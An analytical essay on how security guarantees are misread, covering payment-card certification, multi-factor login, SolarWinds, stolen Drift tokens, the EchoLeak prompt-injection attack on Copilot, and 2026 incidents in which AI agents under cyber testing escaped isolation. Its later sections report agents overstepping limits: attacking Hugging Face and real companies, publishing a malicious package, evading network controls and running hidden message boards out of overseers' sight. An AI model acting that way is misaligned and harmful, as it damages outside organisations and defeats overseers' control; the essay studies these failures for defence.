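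Certificates made it harder to see who was at risk. In June 2017 an Austrian company warned European Union members, but the warning named two certified products, neither of which was Estonia's identity card. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later used their software to link 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those 16. An identity card's certificate may depend on a chip's certificate, which may depend on a particular library, so one mistake can undermine many guarantees.

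### Payment-card companies that passed their inspections

Certificates can cover companies as well as products. The card brands require businesses that handle payment cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

Heartland, a large American payment processor, said it had passed its inspection five years in a row, most recently in April 2008. Intruders got into its processing system the next month, and the breach exposed up to 100 million cards. In a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), Heartland insisted that it had made no significant change between the inspection and the intrusion. In an interview with Brenner (2009), Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, blamed the inspectors for failing to point out important routes of attack.

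Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* describes Visa's position that no company had ever been compliant at the time of its breach. This could be true, since a company can pass an inspection and break the rules a week later. But a shop choosing a processor can only see the result of the last inspection. And if every breach is treated as proof that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count as evidence that the standard is too weak.

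Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told the Senate that the security firm Trustwave had certified the retailer on 20 September 2013. That November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal information of up to 70 million people. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained Verizon's confidential report, nothing would have stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every cash register in Target's shops.

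These cases prove that a company can pass an inspection and then suffer a disastrous breach within weeks or months. They don't show how often this happens, because certified companies that avoid breaches rarely make the news. There might have been more breaches without the standard.

### The LifeLock dispute

American regulators have argued about how much weight such a certificate deserves. In 2010, a court ordered LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, to run a thorough security programme and stop making misleading claims about its service. In 2015, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused LifeLock of violating the order, and the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case.

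LifeLock had passed its card-industry (PCI DSS) inspections and had other independent security reports. The three commissioners who supported the settlement wrote in the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that PCI DSS certification is an important consideration but is "insufficient in and of itself" to establish reasonable security. As an example of what else might be necessary, they cited their recent case against the hotel company Wyndham, where the order also required risk assessments and confirmation that the inspector was independent and had no conflict of interest.

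In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2015) objected that the FTC needed "clear and convincing" evidence and that the certificates made this standard hard to meet. Nobody had shown that the inspectors were unqualified or that subscribers' information had been breached.

Both sides treated the certificates as evidence rather than proof, but they disagreed about whether the FTC's other evidence outweighed them. Outsiders couldn't judge that, because the FTC's motion was under seal and the case settled without a court ruling on it. Ohlhausen's point about the lack of a known breach is relevant but limited, since a company with poor security can avoid a breach for years by luck.

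### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

Some of the best numbers in favour of certification come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. It covers basic protections such as firewalls, security updates and control over who can use which accounts. The standard certificate relies on a self-assessment that a certifier checks, and a higher level adds technical tests.

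Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that certified organisations can receive. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) says that an earlier figure, 80%, came from a comparison with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

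These are large differences, but certification may not have caused all of them. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and the ones that volunteered were probably more careful than average to begin with.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that certification has no effect at all. Each year, 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim. If 90% of certified firms are careful, their overall rate is

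0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.

If only 20% of uncertified firms are careful, their rate is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

Certified firms would make 67% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing.

A 92% difference is harder to explain this way. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as careful ones to account for it. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the protections themselves prevent a good share of the claims, since basic measures such as installing updates promptly block many common attacks.

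Insurance claims are an imperfect measure of incidents. A firm that received its insurance free with a certificate might forget about it or suffer a loss that the policy doesn't cover. Some firms that buy insurance separately may do so because they expect an incident. The 80% figure is easier to interpret than the 92% figure because it compares firms with the same policy, which removes part of this problem.

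The government also commissioned an independent evaluation, which surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. CyberSmart reports that 80% of respondents agreed certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is useful evidence of what organisations believe, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they avoided. A better test would offer free certification to randomly chosen firms from a similar group and compare their later incidents with those of the other firms.

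Even official descriptions of the scheme have overstated the result. The NCSC's leaflet *Cyber Essentials FAQs* prints "92% More resilient" in large type above the statistic about insurance claims. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page says the controls protect against common online threats, then adds that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats". The insurance data can't support that last claim, because common attacks may account for most claims while a rare, skilled attack does far more damage.

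A company deciding whether to get certified needs to know whether certification prevents incidents. Even if it doesn't, a certificate would still help customers find a careful supplier if careful firms were more likely to apply. It could become less useful for this if many customers insisted on certificates, because careless firms would then get them too.

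## Incidents in which authentication worked and the system failed

A login check gives more current evidence than a certificate, because it runs whenever someone asks for access, while a certificate describes a product or company as it was on the day of an inspection. But a successful login only shows who is asking. People easily assume it also shows that the person is allowed to have what they ask for, that they really want it, and that granting it will do no harm.

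### Four questions behind one login

Suppose a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's computer system. The system checks her password and a code from her phone, which is good evidence of who she is. It then checks whether doctors of her grade may prescribe this drug. This second check is called authorisation, and it can refuse the order even after a successful login.

An authorised doctor may also click on the wrong patient's name and send an order she doesn't want. Or she may order what she intended for a patient who is allergic to it. Hospitals have separate checks for these mistakes. The screen may ask her to confirm the patient's date of birth, and a pharmacist may compare the order with the patient's recorded allergies.

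In everyday use the four answers usually agree, because most people who log in to their own accounts want what they ask for, and most of their requests are harmless. This makes it easy to treat a successful login as settling the other three. Doing so is much riskier when a program acts on people's behalf, because its credentials can be valid while its instructions come from a stranger.

### The confused deputy

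The retailer's assistant was a confused deputy when it used its own valid permissions to pay a refund to a stranger. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded statistics there. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

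The operating system correctly identified the compiler and correctly found that it was allowed to write in that directory. The customer had no such permission, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

Tymshare could have programmed the compiler to refuse the billing file's name, but someone would then have had to add every new sensitive file to the list of forbidden names. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable keys that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer who has keys only to their own files can't direct the compiler to anyone else's. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. It also formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

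Capabilities are harder to apply to an AI assistant. The compiler's only error was using the wrong party's authority for one file. The retailer's assistant needs a key to the refund service for its ordinary work, and a stranger's words can influence when it uses that key. Capabilities would help only if the assistant also gave up the key while reading a stranger's email, as the rule of thumb in David C's post requires.

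### SolarWinds and the signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that large organisations use to manage their networks. By September 2019, intruders had broken into SolarWinds' systems. The American government later identified them as Russian intelligence officers. They inserted test code into Orion that autumn, and in early 2020 their program began adding malicious code to Orion while SolarWinds' build system was compiling it. SolarWinds signed the result as usual and offered it to customers as an update.

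A digital signature on an update guarantees that the file was signed with the company's key and that nobody has changed it since. Both were true of the malicious SolarWinds update. A customer who concluded that the update was safe to install mistook a guarantee about the file's origin for a guarantee that it was harmless. Someone who concluded that the file contained only what SolarWinds' engineers had written was wrong about where the guarantee began, because the signature ruled out only changes made after signing and the intruders had changed the file before then.

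SolarWinds told American regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The intruders went further into only a small share of these customers' networks. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims.

The signature still helped, because it forced the intruders to break into SolarWinds itself. Without it, anyone able to interfere with a download could have replaced the update. Customers also had good reason to keep installing updates, since most updates fix flaws that attackers would otherwise use.

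In some victims' networks, the intruders also stole the key the organisation used to sign login tokens. They could then forge tokens that its systems accepted as proof of a completed login, without supplying a password or a second factor.

### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. An employee approves the connection once, and Drift receives an OAuth token, a string of characters that it sends with later requests. Salesforce gives access to whoever presents the token.

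According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. They used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, mostly between 8 and 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

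In Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explained that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. Salesforce had accepted valid tokens for connections that its customers had approved. A valid token proves only that the sender has it, so anyone who took it as proof that Drift was making the request had ignored the threat that tokens could be stolen from Drift's maker.

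It was also easy to misjudge what a login requirement covered. Requiring a password and a phone code from every employee only restricts people who log in, but a company with that rule might believe that nobody could reach its customer records without both. An application with a token doesn't go through the login page, so the thieves never had to produce a code.

The warnings about the theft were also limited in scope. In its notice of 26 August, Google wrote that Salesloft had indicated, "based on data available at the time", that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A company that had read only the first notice might have kept trusting a stolen token for its email.

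Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, so the stolen copies no longer worked there. Cancelling a token is much easier than changing the password of everyone whose data it can reach, which is one reason to use tokens despite the risk.

A similar intrusion hit the web-hosting company Vercel the following April (Vercel, 2026). Attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and took over the employee's Google account. From there they got into the employee's Vercel account and then into internal systems.

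### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Only an organisation's authenticated users can question it, and it can read only what the person asking can read. An employer might reasonably conclude that outsiders cannot get information out of it.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Copilot leak confidential information to an outsider, and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack in detail. The outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents. It then follows the outsider's instructions and writes an answer that causes the employee's own software to send confidential details to the outsider, without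 the employee having to click on anything.

Copilot had authenticated the right employee, who was entitled to read the documents. But the employee had asked a question and did not intend to send anything to a stranger. The login check applied to people who question Copilot, not to people who write the text it reads, so an employer who relied on it to keep outsiders away from the data was mistaken about which threats it covered.

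Besides the login, Microsoft had a classifier to catch hostile instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites Copilot's window could load content from. The researchers got past the classifier with careful wording and past the filter with a kind of link it didn't detect. The list failed because one of the permitted Microsoft services would fetch material from other sites on request. Multiplying the failure rates of these three layers would have understated the risk, because the researchers could study and defeat each layer before moving on to the next.

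Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit because it worked against a product companies were using. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public in June, and reported no evidence that criminals had used it. There is no known victim, but the case is good evidence that the attack was possible.

Among other remedies, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outside the organisation apart from internal documents. But an assistant that ignores outside email can't help an employee answer a customer.

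### Instagram's recovery assistant

Criminals exploited a confused deputy in 2026. Meta had given an AI-assisted support tool the power to help people locked out of Instagram, including by sending password reset links. The tool would send a link for someone else's account to an email address the attacker supplied. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force.

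SecurityWeek called this a classic confused-deputy flaw, because the assistant had access to Meta's account management systems that the attackers lacked. Meta told American authorities that 20,225 people may have been affected. It discovered the breach on 31 May and dated it to 17 April.

A Meta lawyer wrote in a letter to Maine's attorney general that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" (Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*). The lawyer blamed a bug "in a separate code path" (TechNadu, *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit*). Because of the bug, the system didn't check whether the email address belonged to the account.

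The lawyer's statement may be correct about the tool, if the tool was meant to pass on requests and another program was meant to check them. But that doesn't help someone who lost an account, because the danger came from the connection between the two programs. Meta's letter disclosed the bug and the breach, but repeating only the part about the tool would leave a very different impression.

Instagram's password check also worked. It covered only the login page, and the attackers used the recovery process to get a new password that the login page then accepted. Anyone who judged an account's security by the strength of its password misunderstood how much the password check covered. Unlike in EchoLeak, the attackers' route had no identity check. Security Boulevard's *Meta AI Support Data Breach Affects Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) explains that the attackers could hijack only accounts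 without two-factor login.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral was testing under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. Its agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

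Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It added that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting. The "under 12 hours" in the article's title may not include those days.

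If Anthropic's account is right, its own software withstood a determined attack. It would still be a boundary error to conclude that the company's information was secure, since some of it was in systems that other firms had built. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Stamos also described the risk of connecting outside applications as an enormous problem for everyone.

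Readers could also make the opposite mistake and assume, after seeing only a headline about AI agents breaking into Anthropic, that the agents had taken its models. Anthropic says the agents reached no model weights, source code or conversations with customers.

Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither side has named the software or its flaws. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agents got around working login checks on those systems or the checks themselves were faulty.

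### What multi-factor login achieves

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It protected Instagram users from the recovery flaw, and a large study suggests that it stops most attempts to take over accounts.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts that organisations had set up with Microsoft's login service. Specialists examined the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and decided which accounts an intruder had entered. The researchers did not rely on user reports, because many people who discover an intruder just change their password and tell nobody.

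Meyer and colleagues used this sample to estimate the number of compromised accounts in the whole population, borrowing a method that epidemiologists use to estimate drug use. If a clinic treats 100 drug users, and a survey suggests that 5% of all local drug users attend the clinic, there are probably about 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 in the area.

| Accounts | Compromises the specialists found | Estimated compromises in all | Estimated share of accounts compromised |
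|---|---|---|---|
| With multi-factor login | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without it | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is therefore

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

The totals are uncertain because the specialists saw only small fractions of the compromises. But the reduction would still be about 98.9% at the least favourable ends of the researchers' ranges for those fractions.

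Other precautions may explain some of this difference. The researchers didn't assign multi-factor login at random, and organisations that require it are probably more careful in general, just as firms with a Cyber Essentials certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Meyer and colleagues also worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

The first objection applies less to a second part of the study, which covered 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login whose leaked passwords attackers had definitely tried to use. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed about 1% of the time.

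An average like this can hide large differences between kinds of attack. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Suppose that 1,000 attacks consist of 950 automated attempts, 45 bulk phishing messages and five targeted attacks. The number that succeed would be about

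(950 × 0) + (45 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.24) = 3.

The checks would stop 99.7% of all attacks, but a person targeted by a skilled attacker would still have about a one in four chance of losing their account.

The study also measures only whether an intruder got into someone's account. An employee whose Copilot leaked documents through EchoLeak would count as secure, because nobody else had logged in. So would the staff of a company that lost customer records through a Drift token or installed the malicious SolarWinds update, unless the intruders then took over an account. The 99.2% figure is a good reason to turn on multi-factor login, but it doesn't measure how likely a company is to lose data by these other routes.

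### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and they often explain how. They can't show how often people misread a guarantee, because nobody writes one about a company that understood its login checks and lost nothing, or one that misunderstood them and was lucky.

Even a complete list of victims would not help much in estimating how many of Drift's customers believed that a valid token proved Drift was making the request. The thieves had the same tokens whatever customers believed, so roughly the same number of companies would have lost data whether 5% or 95% held that belief.

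The reports also rarely record what anyone believed beforehand. Many administrators probably took SolarWinds' signature to mean the update was safe, but some must have known that a supplier can be hacked and installed the update anyway because keeping the old software seemed riskier. Those administrators accepted a risk that turned out badly, but they did not misread the signature.

The reported figures are also uncertain. This Week in Security reported that Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people" that intruders had compromised their accounts. According to SecurityWeek, Meta's lawyer indicated that the true number could be smaller, because some people who reset a password through the tool may have been the rightful owners. Reports omit attacks that nobody has noticed. The SolarWinds intruders' malicious updates were available from March 2020, but the public learned of them only in December,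 after a security firm that used Orion investigated a breach of its own systems.

Researchers can measure how often people misread a guarantee only by questioning them whether or not anything has gone wrong, as Google's researchers did with the browser padlock icon.

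## The 2026 incidents in AI test environments believed to be isolated

The instructions for a test can show what people believed beforehand, which most incident reports do not. In several tests, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, and they used it to break into the systems of real organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing also escaped an isolated environment and attacked another company.

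AI developers run these tests to find out how well a model can attack computers. They usually switch off some of the released version's safeguards, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to try. Isolation then has to protect everyone outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing without the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

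### OpenAI's shared package service

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test gets software with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which proves that the attack succeeded.

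Each agent ran in its own container, a kind of sandbox with separate files and programs. Agents often need to install software packages. To keep the containers from contacting public download sites, OpenAI ran an internal service, Artifactory, that fetched packages for them. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach Artifactory, and many used the same login.

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that the agents were "meant to be fully isolated from one another", but that, as they understand it, the package service was not designed to keep its users apart. An agent with permission to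 install packages could see traces of what other agents had fetched and leave text for them to find. Even a container that worked perfectly could not prevent this, because the messages passed through a service outside it.

### From the first notes to the intrusion

The message board began on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. They used the login OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to break in. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the service that gave them internet access. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

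On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

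The agents continued until their heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. On 5 July, staff investigating the crash discovered that agents had taken administrator control. Staff took the service offline that day. Over 5 and 6 July, they removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about, and started a fresh copy of the service. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that this erased all the messages on the old board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

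Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the package service. The earliest resumed run that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours before. Later that day, the agents set up new message boards, including one where they wrote messages as folder names. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got around them through the package service.

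On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production workers, which process users' datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

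Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, agents in other test runs broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure and set off an alert. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

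### Whether OpenAI mistook repairs for isolation

The people who approved the restart on 7 July may have reasoned that the environment was isolated again because staff had fixed the faults through which agents had escaped. This is an inference from the order of events, since OpenAI has not published what those people believed.

The repairs fit this reading, because they dealt with the faults staff had found but kept the shared service that connected the agents. The folder-name board needed only the permissions that agents used to install packages. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. On-call staff had seen the board on 27 June, but apparently that information had not reached the leaders.

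OpenAI's timeline includes three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, all of which failed. These failures gave little reason for reassurance. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. That limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, and the agents were looking for new routes.

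Staff may instead have suspected that the service had more flaws but decided that the tests were worth the risk. That would have been a poor decision, but not a misreading of what the repairs guaranteed. Or they may have thought of the problem as a crash and a stolen administrator account, without asking whether the agents were still isolated. Wijk and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the scope of their work, and they saw only one transcript from before the service was replaced.

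OpenAI's changes after July went well beyond fixing individual flaws. It removed the package service from that research environment and now puts high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation. OpenAI also warns in its report that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because systems change and new gaps appear.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

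OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, which Anthropic identifies as Irregular in the three it reported first. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a flag from a target machine. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection.

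In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which the model used to access the company's database.

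An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to defeat any barrier to get online. The statement that they had no internet access was false, and it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to check that configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims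 about the environment.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic had said that its July report reflected its current understanding. A reader who took the report to mean that there were only three incidents would have been wrong.

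Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

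This search is much better evidence than the first because it covered far more kinds of activity. But finding four known incidents is a small test of a search. A search that catches each incident with probability 0.47, independently of the others, still has about a 5% chance of finding all four. So by the usual 95% standard, the result doesn't rule out that the search misses half of all such incidents. The search's designers also already knew what those four looked like.

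### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic's main reason was that Claude repeatedly called the environment a simulation in its written reasoning. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and problems with the models' behaviour. On 9 September, it concluded that the behaviour was misaligned and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

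The September assessment describes two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5, which could recognise signs of a real system but rarely did so while working on its task. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the model's run separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

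Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package. In some replays, researchers added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. If the model had acted mainly because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, the added evidence should have changed its behavior more.

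A blunt statement that the system was on the public internet worked better. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Reminders about the permitted targets also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

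In these experiments, comparisons between replays are more reliable than any single percentage, because researchers edited the transcripts, other AI models graded most of the results, and each replay started after the model had already made some progress on its plan.

Anthropic also revised a more hopeful conclusion. In July, it reported that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real, and treated this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers later replayed that run, the model continued the attack in most cases. The single good result that had looked like evidence of a better model may have been luck.

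### Newer models in a simulated version

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models under the same conditions. The test had no solution within its stated limits, so a model could succeed only by going beyond them. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

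That is a large improvement, but it is hard to know how much of it would carry over to a real system. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might stop if the target were real, so the 30% figure would be too high. But they might also behave better when they recognise a test, so the figure could be too low. Anthropic acknowledges that its set-up makes the result difficult to interpret.

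Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, METR appears to have published no findings on the four incidents.

METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Neither confirms or contradicts Anthropic's account of the incidents.

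### The British test with internet access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, although it knew that its test environment was connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute called internet access a "deliberate part" of its testing and had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

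The agents were supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they instead took 19 actions trying to hack outsiders. They created fake online identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The project's developer refused the code, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

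Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of the actions and that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The testers knew that the agents could reach real people but misjudged what the agents would do.

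The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests. It was unsure when the agents had understood that their actions were real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested. Either could also explain the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation.

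### Faulty infrastructure or faulty behaviour

The table compares the conditions in the three sets of tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | None | None | Open |
| How the agents got online | Unknown flaws in a shared service | A connection left open by mistake | The testers provided it |
| What the instructions said | Use only the intended flaw | There is no internet access | No explicit list of prohibited actions |
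| Who first noticed the intrusion or attempt | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI |

Faulty infrastructure let the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reach real targets. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is almost certainly right, since a model with no connection can't attack an outside company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That fairly describes how Claude got online, but it doesn't explain why Claude attacked what it found there.

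The British incident is good evidence that infrastructure is only part of the explanation, because agents misbehaved even though the network worked as planned. In Anthropic's simulation, models facing the same situation took harmful actions at very different rates, so differences between the models must also matter.

Unclear instructions may also have contributed. Anthropic's prompts didn't say which systems Claude could attack, and hacking exercises encourage models to look for unexpected routes. This explanation fits OpenAI's agents less well, because their instructions limited them to the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

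The design of the ExploitGym test gave those agents a motive. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, many of which were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they had already found a way to produce the flags.

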